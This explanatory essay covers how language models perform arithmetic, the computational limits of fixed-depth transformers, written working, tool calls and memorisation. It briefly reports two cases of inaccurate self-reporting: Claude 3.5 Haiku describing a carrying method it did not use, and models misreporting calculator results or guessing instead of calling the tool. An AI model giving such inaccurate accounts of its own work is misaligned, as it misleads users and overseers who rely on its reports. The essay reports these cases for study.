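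They found that the vectors for numbers lie approximately on a helix, a shape like a spring, with one straight direction for size and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The formula for a number *a* combines nine values, which are *a* itself and, for each period *T*, these two:

cos(360° × *a* / *T*) and sin(360° × *a* / *T*)

The circle with a period of 10 records a number's last digit, and the one with a period of 2 records whether the number is odd or even.

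The researchers tested whether the network uses this helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the vector for that number with one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the network's own vector for the right number. A general statistical summary of the same size, chosen without any theory about numbers, raised it by 6.1. Removing the helix from the vectors harmed addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

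According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds by the clock method. Attention heads carry the two helices to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into token scores.

For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with a period of 10 are 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle for numbers that end in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle for 95. The table shows how well other answers would fit if all four circles had equal weight, which is a simplification.

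| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The strongest competing answers are the numbers 10 below and 10 above the right one. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern well. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. The network seems to make these mistakes when it converts the helix to a token. Forgotten carries do not explain them, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

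195 would score the same as 95 on these four circles, so the network must also use something else, such as the straight direction. That direction alone would not be enough. Numbers in GPT-J lie very close to a straight line, but when the researchers added positions along it and took the nearest number, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent. A small error in position along the line changes the answer, and the circles help to correct it.

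The middle step is the weakest part of the account. Kantamneni and Tegmark found components that take in the helices for the two numbers and produce one for their sum, but they could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that defines the clock method. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B may use additional methods.

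### The size and the last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for its feed-forward layers from units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons because few are active at once. They then traced how the features influenced each other and checked the main steps by intervening in the original model.

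The model computed 36 + 59 along two paths at the same time. One path combined features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 into an estimate of about 92. The other combined a feature for numbers ending in 6 with one for numbers ending in 9 to get the last digit, 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The estimate determines the tens instead, so it has to be accurate enough to rule out 85 and 105. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, where adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 gives 1995. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to complete written sums.

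When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, but the researchers had traced a different method. The model was trained on many explanations of addition written by people, but it learned to do addition separately, by predicting the results. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, even when the answer is right.

The study traced this sum in detail because the model got it right. It can't show how often the two paths would conflict on other sums, or what the model would do then.

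### How far the accounts agree

These studies describe the parts of similar networks in different terms. Nikankin and colleagues classify individual neurons by the inputs that activate them, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vectors that neurons take as input, and Lindsey and colleagues follow features through several layers. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with a period of 5 will be most active for numbers such as 2, 7, 12 and 17, a pattern that Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a rule about remainders. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with a period of 100, or from the straight direction, can respond to a range of numbers. The last-digit path in Claude corresponds to the circle with a period of 10, and the estimate of size corresponds to the circle with a period of 100 and the straight direction.

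Most of these findings are therefore compatible. The disagreement is about how the network gets from the two numbers to their sum. If neurons jointly calculate the products in the trigonometric formulas, the network has one general rule with some noise. If each neuron responds to its own approximate condition, the network has many heuristics that happen to cover most sums. The vectors for numbers look much the same in both cases. Nobody has isolated the products in a large language model, so heuristics are the better-supported description of this step.

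Models may also differ in how they add. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma4-12B-it on sums and differences from 0 to 99. They trained a program to find the 22 directions in the network's vectors that best controlled the answer, then tested the 11 that came closest to circles. Such directions had 84 per cent of the effect of the full set in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23 per cent in Gemma. The helix therefore does not describe how all language models represent numbers.

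### Carrying when each digit is a token

Every sum traced in the Llama, Pythia and GPT-J models has a single-token answer. A network that produces the whole answer as one token never has to work out one digit from another, so it has little need to learn to carry. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a network that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a network of this kind, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. The network writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for the carry into a column before it has written any of the digits to the right. A calculator starts on the right and has already computed each carry by the time it is needed.

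The researchers describe the carry by a quantity they call the carry potential. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this down gives the carry, 1. The hundreds digits add to 5, and the carry makes the first digit of the answer 6, so the full answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates this potential with a random error and then rounds it down. If so, mistakes should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. They found this pattern, and their formula fit best when the error had a standard deviation of about 0.05. The table shows the chance of a wrong carry under this formula.

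| Carry potential | Right carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 1.90 | 1 | 2% |
| 1.96 | 1 | 21% |
| 1.99 | 1 | 42% |

The estimate became less precise when there were more numbers to add, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers gives a wrong carry about 5 per cent of the time.

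Probes could usually read the sum of a column's digits, even when the network wrote the wrong digit. The network alone got 86.3 per cent of digits right. Combining a probe's estimate of the column sum with the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while combining the true column sum with a probe's estimate of the carry raised it to 90.5 per cent. So the carry is the main source of error, although some mistakes come from the column sum.

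GPT-J's errors had no clear connection with carrying, but Qwen's are mostly carrying errors. The difference probably comes largely from the tokens, because GPT-J outputs a whole number at once, while Qwen must produce a definite carry for every digit. Qwen has something closer to the parts of the school method, but it estimates the carry instead of following an exact rule for passing a 1 to the next column.

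Wen and colleagues also pushed the network's final vectors in the direction from states where it wrote 4 with a carry of 1 to states where it wrote 5 with a carry of 2. This changed the digit, and a smaller push was enough when the potential was close to 2. But the same direction also points from the token 4 to the token 5, so a push this close to the output could change the digit without affecting any representation of the carry. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the pattern of mistakes.

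### The same sum in words, code and pictures

A calculator uses the same circuit for every sum, whatever problem the user is trying to solve. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether language models similarly use the same neurons for the same arithmetic when its form changes. They gave three Llama-3 models the same arithmetic as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, with numbers and answers from 0 to 999. To find the neurons, they used only problems that each model had answered correctly.

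For each form, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. Many of the highest-ranked neurons were the same in all three forms. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later feed-forward layers preserved most of the performance on addition, and removing them destroyed that performance. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They then took sums that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

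Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. Their result supports this only for the last layers, which read an answer in the same way whatever form the problem took. The network could still have calculated the answer differently depending on the form, because the copied neurons are in layers where the answer is already becoming readable, and the transfer may simply insert the finished answer.

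The neurons' roles also differed somewhat between forms. Only 53.9 per cent of the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B belonged to the same families of heuristics in all three forms, though most of the others had some families in common. A neuron might, for example, respond to a range of answers in symbols and also to a range of first numbers in code. We might expect this from a collection of approximate rules shaped by many kinds of text.

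Juan and colleagues similarly compared typed problems with pictures of the same problems in Gemma, using only problems it answered correctly in both forms. Directions that controlled the answer for text had a much weaker effect on pictures, and vice versa. When the operation was the same, reusing directions from one form unchanged in the other recovered 53 per cent of the effect on average. Applying a single rotation and change of scale raised this to 91 per cent. The network therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same pattern for both forms, but orients the pattern differently.

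Gemma writes one digit per token, and researchers found that it has information about the second digit before it writes the first. They took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped the network's activations only along directions that don't affect its choice of the first digit. The first digit almost always stayed the same, and in 77.6 per cent of cases the second changed to match the other number. The network therefore doesn't work out each digit only when it is about to write it. The experiment doesn't show how the network calculated the number, because the swap took place late in the network, in layer 43 of 48.

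### How to recognise an exact procedure

A single accuracy figure can't show that a network adds exactly. Its errors are more informative, especially on nearly identical sums that need different carries. For example, in 2,745 + 3,254, the hundreds, tens and ones columns each add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 5,999. Changing the last 4 to a 5 makes the answer 6,000. The carry potentials for the thousands column are 0.999 and 1.000. A network that estimates the potential, as Qwen seems to do, would often confuse these two cases, but a calculator handles both as easily as any other sum. A network that follows an exact procedure but occasionally slips might also make mistakes here, because the second sum has more carries to pass on. However, it should not suddenly fail at the threshold of 1 when the number of carries stays the same.

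An experiment on the carry should avoid copying the finished digit as well. For example, researchers could record the activity that represents a carry of 1 while a network adds 2 and 3 in one column, where the carry makes it write 6. They could then insert that activity while the network adds 4 and 4 in a column with no carry, where it would normally write 8. The network should now write 9, and if it writes 6 instead, they have copied the answer. The same insertion should work for all 100 pairs of digits. With 4 and 5, it should change the 9 to a 0 and raise the digit to the left by one. The network writes the left digit first, so researchers have to insert the carry before then.

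The last test is to use numbers longer than any in the training text, which requires a model whose training text is public. For models like Llama3-8B, the numbers must also be too large to fit in a single token, because success with single-token numbers up to 1,000 would not show that the model adds column by column. A model that does should also be able to handle more than two numbers, since only the carry gets larger. GPT-NeoX-20B did well with two numbers, but Baeumel and colleagues found that its accuracy was at most 12 per cent with three numbers to add or subtract, even though every answer was below 520.

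## What a fixed number of steps rules out, and what written working and tools add

A calculator applies its column rule once for each column, so a longer sum takes more steps. A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, whether the sum has two digits or two hundred. A longer prompt needs more arithmetic because attention has more positions to compare, but those comparisons run in parallel, so the number of operations that must run one after another stays the same.

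Some calculations seem to need more steps in sequence than a model's fixed number allows. A model can get the extra steps by writing intermediate results into its text (written working, or chain of thought) or by having another program do the calculation.

### One bit of memory

The even process generates strings of 0s and 1s in which 1s appear only in blocks of even length. In *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield simulated 10,000 symbols of it. The sequence 011 occurred 1,655 times and 010 never occurred. Their program recovered the process's two hidden states from contexts of only three symbols, even though no Markov chain of finite order is equivalent to the process.

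A context of fixed length fails when it contains only 1s, because it doesn't show where the block of 1s began. This happens one time in 32 with ten symbols of context, and one time in 1,024 with twenty. The best prediction is then a 2/3 probability of another 1, although the true probability is either 1/2 or 1. A predictor that remembers one bit, whether the number of 1s so far in the block is odd or even, never has this problem.

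In his notes, Shalizi argues that a language model can never switch to the representation with one lasting bit, however long its context, though he admits he has no idea what this means in practice.

For text inside the context window, the difference is smaller than his description suggests. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a single transformer layer can compute whether a count is odd or even. In the text 0110111, for example, every finished block of 1s has an even length, so the total number of 1s is odd exactly when the current block's length is odd. An attention head that gives all seven positions equal weight computes the share of 1s, which is 5/7. From this share and the length of the text, the feed-forward layer can compute that the count is odd, so another 1 must follow. The network can recompute this bit for every token instead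 of storing it.

This method depends on averaging. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that certain transformers whose heads each attend to a single position can't tell odd counts from even ones. As Shalizi says, anything outside the window is still lost. For this process the loss is negligible, because the chance of 2,048 1s in a row is below 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

### What one pass can compute

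Counting works for the even process because the order of the 1s doesn't matter. When order matters, a network can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, so that each layer doubles the stretch of text covered, as when matching long patterns. A text of 1,024 symbols takes ten layers, and one of a million takes twenty. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can track any machine with a finite number of states this way if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

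For many such machines, a fixed number of layers is enough because a combination of counters and simple memory units can replace the step-by-step tracking. One example is following a ball under four cups while someone swaps them, even if the network has to give the position of every cup. With five cups, this replacement is impossible. A fixed number of layers could then track a sequence of swaps of any length only if two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

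*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that any transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Besides the AND, OR and NOT gates of a calculator, these circuits have gates that test whether at least a given number of inputs are 1. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, as researchers generally believe, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations or check a sentence against every grammar it might be given.

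The proof assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers and that the length in bits of the numbers it computes with grows with the logarithm of the text's length. That is just enough to identify a position in the text, so a text of 2,048 tokens needs 11 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the same limit holds even with far more precision than any practical system has.

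Two other qualifications to this limit matter more. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time. The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't establish the length at which a particular model will fail. Large models have dozens of layers, and combining a million tokens in pairs takes only about twenty rounds. Depth alone may therefore rule out little at the lengths people use, although a network would first have to learn a method that needs so few rounds.

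### Text as memory

Written working lets the network store its intermediate results. A model that follows the even process could write "odd" or "even" after every symbol. Each new label depends only on the last label and the latest symbol, so a context of a few tokens is enough, however long the block of 1s becomes. A model tracking the five cups could write their order after every swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the computational power gained from written working depends on how the amount of working grows with the length of the input, *n*.

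| Amount of working | Tokens written if *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the five cups |
| Proportional to a power of *n* | A million, for *n*² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

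They had proved only a somewhat looser limit for the second row, so the table gives the tighter one from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. A few extra tokens therefore add little in theory. The large gain comes when the written working grows at least as fast as the problem, as a calculator's steps do.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the lower rows by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token of working records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find what the current cell contains, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position. It then finds the latest earlier step at that position and reads the symbol written at that step.

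Attention produces averages, not totals, so position 3 appears as 3/10 at step 10 and as 3/15 at step 15. The network can match the two by storing the pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/15, 1/15) and scaling each to length 1. The scaled pairs are identical, so their dot product is 1. The dot product for different positions is lower, but only slightly. It is 0.997 for positions 3 and 4, and about 0.999999995 for positions 100 and 101.

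The proof therefore assumes attention that puts all its weight on the position with the highest score, however narrow the lead, whereas real transformers spread the weight across positions. It also changes the normalisation step slightly and has each position ignore its own token. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work proved that ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the written working has no length limit. None of these proofs shows that training finds suitable parameters, or that a trained model writes every step correctly.

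### Multiplication is possible in one pass

A transformer of fixed depth can multiply long numbers if it is wide enough, even though people need many steps to do it. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves this, and the table shows how wide the transformer has to be for numbers of *n* digits. In "standard" precision, which the paper treats as a model of 32-bit numbers, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length. "Low" precision is a small fixed number of bits, such as 4 or 8.

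| Task | Standard precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | The same width for any *n* | Up to about *n*² |
| Adding many numbers | The same width for any *n* | Grows faster than any power of the input's size |
| Multiplying two numbers | Up to about *n*² | Grows faster than any power of the input's size |

Developers often run models at low precision to save memory. When Feng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B this way, it still added two numbers adequately but became much worse at the other two tasks.

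The leading models of 2023 were bad at multiplication. Dziri, Lu and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 per cent of the time. GPT-4 also did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps, which Merrill and Sabharwal cite as a sign of the limits on sequential reasoning. That explanation is doubtful for multiplication, because a network of fixed depth can multiply at standard precision, so the errors are more likely due to training.

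### What ordinary training missed

For example, to multiply 36 by 59, we need to multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other and group the products by column.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 × 9 = 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 = 57 | 5 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 5 = 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
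| Thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The answer is 2,124. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen products of single digits, and the thousands digit of the result depends on ten of them. When adding, each column brings in only one new pair of digits.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems, with the units digit written first. When trained only on questions and answers, a two-layer network and a twelve-layer network each got about 80 per cent of individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole products. The two-layer network quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but never learned the four in between.

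Another two-layer network learned to multiply perfectly. At first, its training text included the full working. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of working, until only the question and the answer remained. By the end, the network did the working within its layers instead of writing it out.

Bai and colleagues then traced how the network did this. Each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the products for that column from those positions. A probe could read the running total much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. The successful network also represented digits on circles, much as language models do when they add.

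The researchers then trained the two-layer network without written working again, but penalised it when certain heads did not carry the running total. This raised its accuracy to 99 per cent, so two layers were enough for the task. Ordinary training had settled on parameters that lacked the links between distant digits, and no small change to those parameters led towards better ones.

Training without working can still succeed. A later paper, Wei's (2026) *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, describes how other researchers raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent. They reversed the order of the answer's digits, used deeper networks, started with short numbers and balanced the training examples.

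### A different layout for the digits

Wei disputes the diagnosis. He argues that the distant links appear only because researchers write both numbers in a single line and ask for the answer at once. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits and a carry.

He puts the products in a grid instead. In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, which gives four products, all equal to 1. One belongs in the units place, two in the twos place and one in the fours place. Each value moves diagonally, one cell per step, until it reaches the column where the answer forms. There, a total of 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 to the next place, so the totals 1, 2 and 1 become 1001, which is 9. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

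Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to carry out one such step, using numbers of 2 to 6 bits. A program then applied the network repeatedly until the grid stopped changing. It multiplied every test pair correctly, including 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers (about 1,230 decimal digits each), which took 4,106 steps.

The result is impressive, but the layout explains only part of it. The grid already contains the products of the individual digits, the training examples showed each step of the correct procedure, and the program rounded every value to a whole number after each step. Most importantly, the number of steps grew with the length of the numbers, as in a calculator. Transformers that received the same grid learned the single step perfectly, but failed when the program applied them repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. Wei replies that the layout and the network design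 can't be separated. This claim is weaker than saying that distant links between digits were never the problem, since those links do exist for a transformer that reads the digits in a line.

### Longer inputs and the numbering of positions

Those failures are typical. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track many kinds of finite-state machine, and the transformers' shallow solutions worked poorly at lengths that training had not covered. This happens with the even process because the feed-forward layer has to switch between "odd" and "even" each time the count of 1s rises by one. If no training text has more than forty 1s, training doesn't determine what the layer does at a count of 41.

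Attention also spreads out as a text gets longer. In the earlier induction-head example, the match received 97 per cent of the weight among five positions. With the same scores in a text of 1,000 tokens, it would receive only 13 per cent. Wei blames this kind of dependence on size for his transformers' failures, and found that two standard ways of encoding positions didn't help.

Position coding matters because the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. With one digit per token, the two units digits are three places apart in 36+59 but five places apart in 3600+5900. A network that has learned to look three places back will pick the wrong digit in the longer sum. One remedy, position coupling, gives digits of the same place value the same position number, so that the units digits match at any length. According to Wei, such methods and written working have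 extended success to two or three times the training length. In position coupling, a person supplies the alignment, which is part of what an engineer builds into a calculator.

Written working helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments too. Transformers trained to write out each state and rely mainly on recent tokens learned the step-by-step method instead of a shortcut. Each step then looks the same however long the sequence is, which removes one cause of failure, but the model has to get many more steps right.

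### A thousand moves without a mistake

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested how well reasoning models carry out long procedures. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt made little difference.

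Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could output. He also pointed out that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so a model could only fail them. Models did well when he asked them for a program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi instead of the moves themselves.

The river puzzle objection is decisive for the versions it covers. The length objection explains only part of the Hanoi results. If a move takes about ten tokens, a fifteen-disc solution takes some 330,000, far above the experiment's limit of 64,000. But a ten-disc solution takes only about 10,000, and the models failed on that too.

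Small slips could explain much of that. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes all 1,023 moves in 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per move, it almost never succeeds. The theory of written working assumes that every step is correct, so it doesn't rule out such failures. Slips don't explain why the models wrote less working on the hardest puzzles even though they had room for more.

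Checking each step can keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a language model produced each move, and the system took several votes on it before continuing. The result shows that a very long procedure can succeed even when its individual steps are unreliable, if errors are corrected along the way. It doesn't show that a model would organise such a task unaided, because people designed the division into steps.

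### Passing the calculation to a program

A tool call replaces the model's own arithmetic with an algorithm written by people. For example, a model with access to a calculator can use it to work out the cost of 4,817 items at £3,926 each.

1. The software around the model adds a description of the calculator to the prompt, including the format for a request.
2. The model writes a request in that format, one token at a time, with the expression 4817*3926.
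3. The software recognises the format, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator.
4. The calculator returns 18911542, and the software adds this to the text.
5. The model continues from the longer text and writes that the total is £18,911,542.

Calling a calculator doesn't change the model's parameters. The result enters the context window as text, like a number the user had typed. The calculator takes as many steps as the digits require, so the product it returns doesn't depend on the transformer's depth or arithmetic ability.

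A calculator does not prevent errors in forming the request. In the problem about the five small kiwis, a model that enters 44+58+88-5 will get 185, which is correct for that expression but the wrong answer to the problem. A model may also drop a digit when it copies a long number into the expression. Copying is easier than multiplying, because each digit of the copy depends on only one digit of the original, but a number with hundreds of digits still gives many chances for a mistake. The model may also misreport the result, or guess instead of calling the calculator.

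A program can replace a long procedure as well as a single sum. The instructions for the Tower of Hanoi fit in a few lines of code, whatever the number of discs, so a model that writes them correctly has to produce perhaps a hundred tokens instead of 330,000. Lawsen's version of the task was much easier because it tested only whether a model could state the procedure, while the original also tested whether the model could carry it out.

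The same distinction matters for arithmetic scores. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using tools. Unless the tester switches those tools off, a score may measure the network and the tools together.

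## Whether success comes from stored examples or from general rules

A correct answer looks the same whether a model stored it during training or worked it out by a rule that covers many questions. An experiment with images showed that many networks are large enough to store their training examples, so limited size does not force them to learn rules to do well.

### Networks that fit random labels

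In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same networks again. A ship might be labeled a frog, so a network could get the labels right only by storing them. The table shows two network designs of similar size.

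| Network and labels | Training images right | New images right |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, true labels | 100% | 86% |
| Inception, random labels | 100% | 10% |
| Fully connected, true labels | 100% | 52% |
| Fully connected, random labels | 100% | 10% |

Storing the labels takes little room. A label chosen at random from ten classes carries 3.3 bits of information, so 50,000 training labels carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's 1.65 million parameters.

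Classical learning theory explains generalisation by a limit on what a machine can fit. If the machine can fit only a few kinds of labelling, a good fit to many examples is unlikely to be luck. A network that fits random labels has no such limit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that such a network doesn't contradict the theory, which only gives conditions that guarantee success. But the theory doesn't explain why the network succeeds on real photographs.

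Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual methods of discouraging complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large parameters. Inception's accuracy on new images fell only from 89 to 86 per cent, so these methods aren't the main explanation for that accuracy either. Both designs fitted the true labels perfectly, but Inception, which applies the same small filters all over an image, did far better on new images. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data, and the design influences which of them training finds.

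### Where each machine's generalisation comes from

A calculator handles unseen sums using a rule that a person can prove correct, and an n-gram table handles unseen sequences using a smoothing formula that a person chose. How a network handles unseen inputs depends on its design and training method, which favour some solutions over others, usually in ways that no one specified explicitly.

For example, suppose a network with two parameters receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. If its only training example is that 1 and 1 give 2, any two parameters that add up to 2 fit that example perfectly.

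| *w*₁, *w*₂ | Answer for 1 and 1 | Answer for 36 and 59 | *w*₁² + *w*₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 95 | 2 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 72 | 4 |
| 100, −98 | 2 | −2,182 | 19,604 |

If both parameters start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally at every step, because both inputs in the training example are 1. Both parameters end at 1, so the network adds correctly after training on a single example. In linear models generally, gradient descent from zero finds the parameters with the smallest sum of squares among those that best fit the training data. This tendency produces the right rule here only because the task is addition. If the true rule were "double the first number", the same training would give 95 for the inputs 36 and 59, when the correct answer is 72.

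*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains generalisation by such preferences, which it calls soft inductive biases. A soft bias favours other solutions that fit equally well, but it does not rule out the parameters 100 and −98 as a hard restriction would. A large network can therefore find a pattern when the data has one and still be able to store random labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a common version of this account, in which the favoured solutions work because they are "simple". They know of no theorem that connects an individual solution's simplicity to its success on new data. Simplicity also depends on how we describe a solution. The family of curves sin(α*x*), for example, has only one parameter, yet by classical measures its capacity to fit data is unlimited. The objection seems right. A preference for certain solutions explains which one a network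 finds, but a full explanation also has to show why that solution suits photographs, sentences or sums.

### A guarantee from compression

A mathematical guarantee is possible if somebody fixes the preference before training, in the form of a code that gives some networks short descriptions and others long ones. Few networks can have short descriptions, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them fitted many examples by luck. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces bounds based on such preferences to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s. A standard version for error rates is

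error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((*C* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here *C* is the length of the trained network's description in bits, *n* is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, *C* is 128 billion. If the documents average 1,000 tokens and each counts as one example, *n* is 15 billion and the last term is about 1.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing. A useful bound would require a shorter description or more examples.

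*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2023) shortened the description by limiting how training could change the random starting parameters and then compressing the changes. This gave the first useful bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds. But the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, as the follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges. The newer method counts tokens instead of documents as examples, and gives useful bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3's training text, the last term above would fall from 1.7 to 0.05 if the tokens were independent. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so the simple formula doesn't apply and the proof needs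 a different method.

Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't simply better at repeating their training data. This follows from their bounds on average performance, since a compressed model that had only stored its training text would have no such guarantee on new text. But a small enough n-gram table could have a similar guarantee, because short word sequences recur in new text too. The bounds also don't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, or that a model can do sums longer than those in its training text.

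### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits. No sequence helps to predict another, so a trained model can compress the sequences only if it has stored something about them. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

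At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. Even if a program could compress that text to one bit per token, the model could hold only 0.2 per cent of it.

The figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, and Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimate 0.5 to 1 for random strings of 0s and 1s. These lower estimates strengthen the conclusion that a large model can't contain its corpus.

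A 3.6-gigabyte model can still contain a lot of text. If a novel has 130,000 tokens, and a model that knows English well needs three additional bits per token to reproduce it exactly, the novel takes 390,000 bits. At that rate, 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 74,000 such novels if the model stored nothing else.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. With small datasets, the models stored individual passages, and their predictions of new text began to improve only when the dataset exceeded their capacity. The researchers suggest that once a model runs out of capacity, it has to share information between passages.

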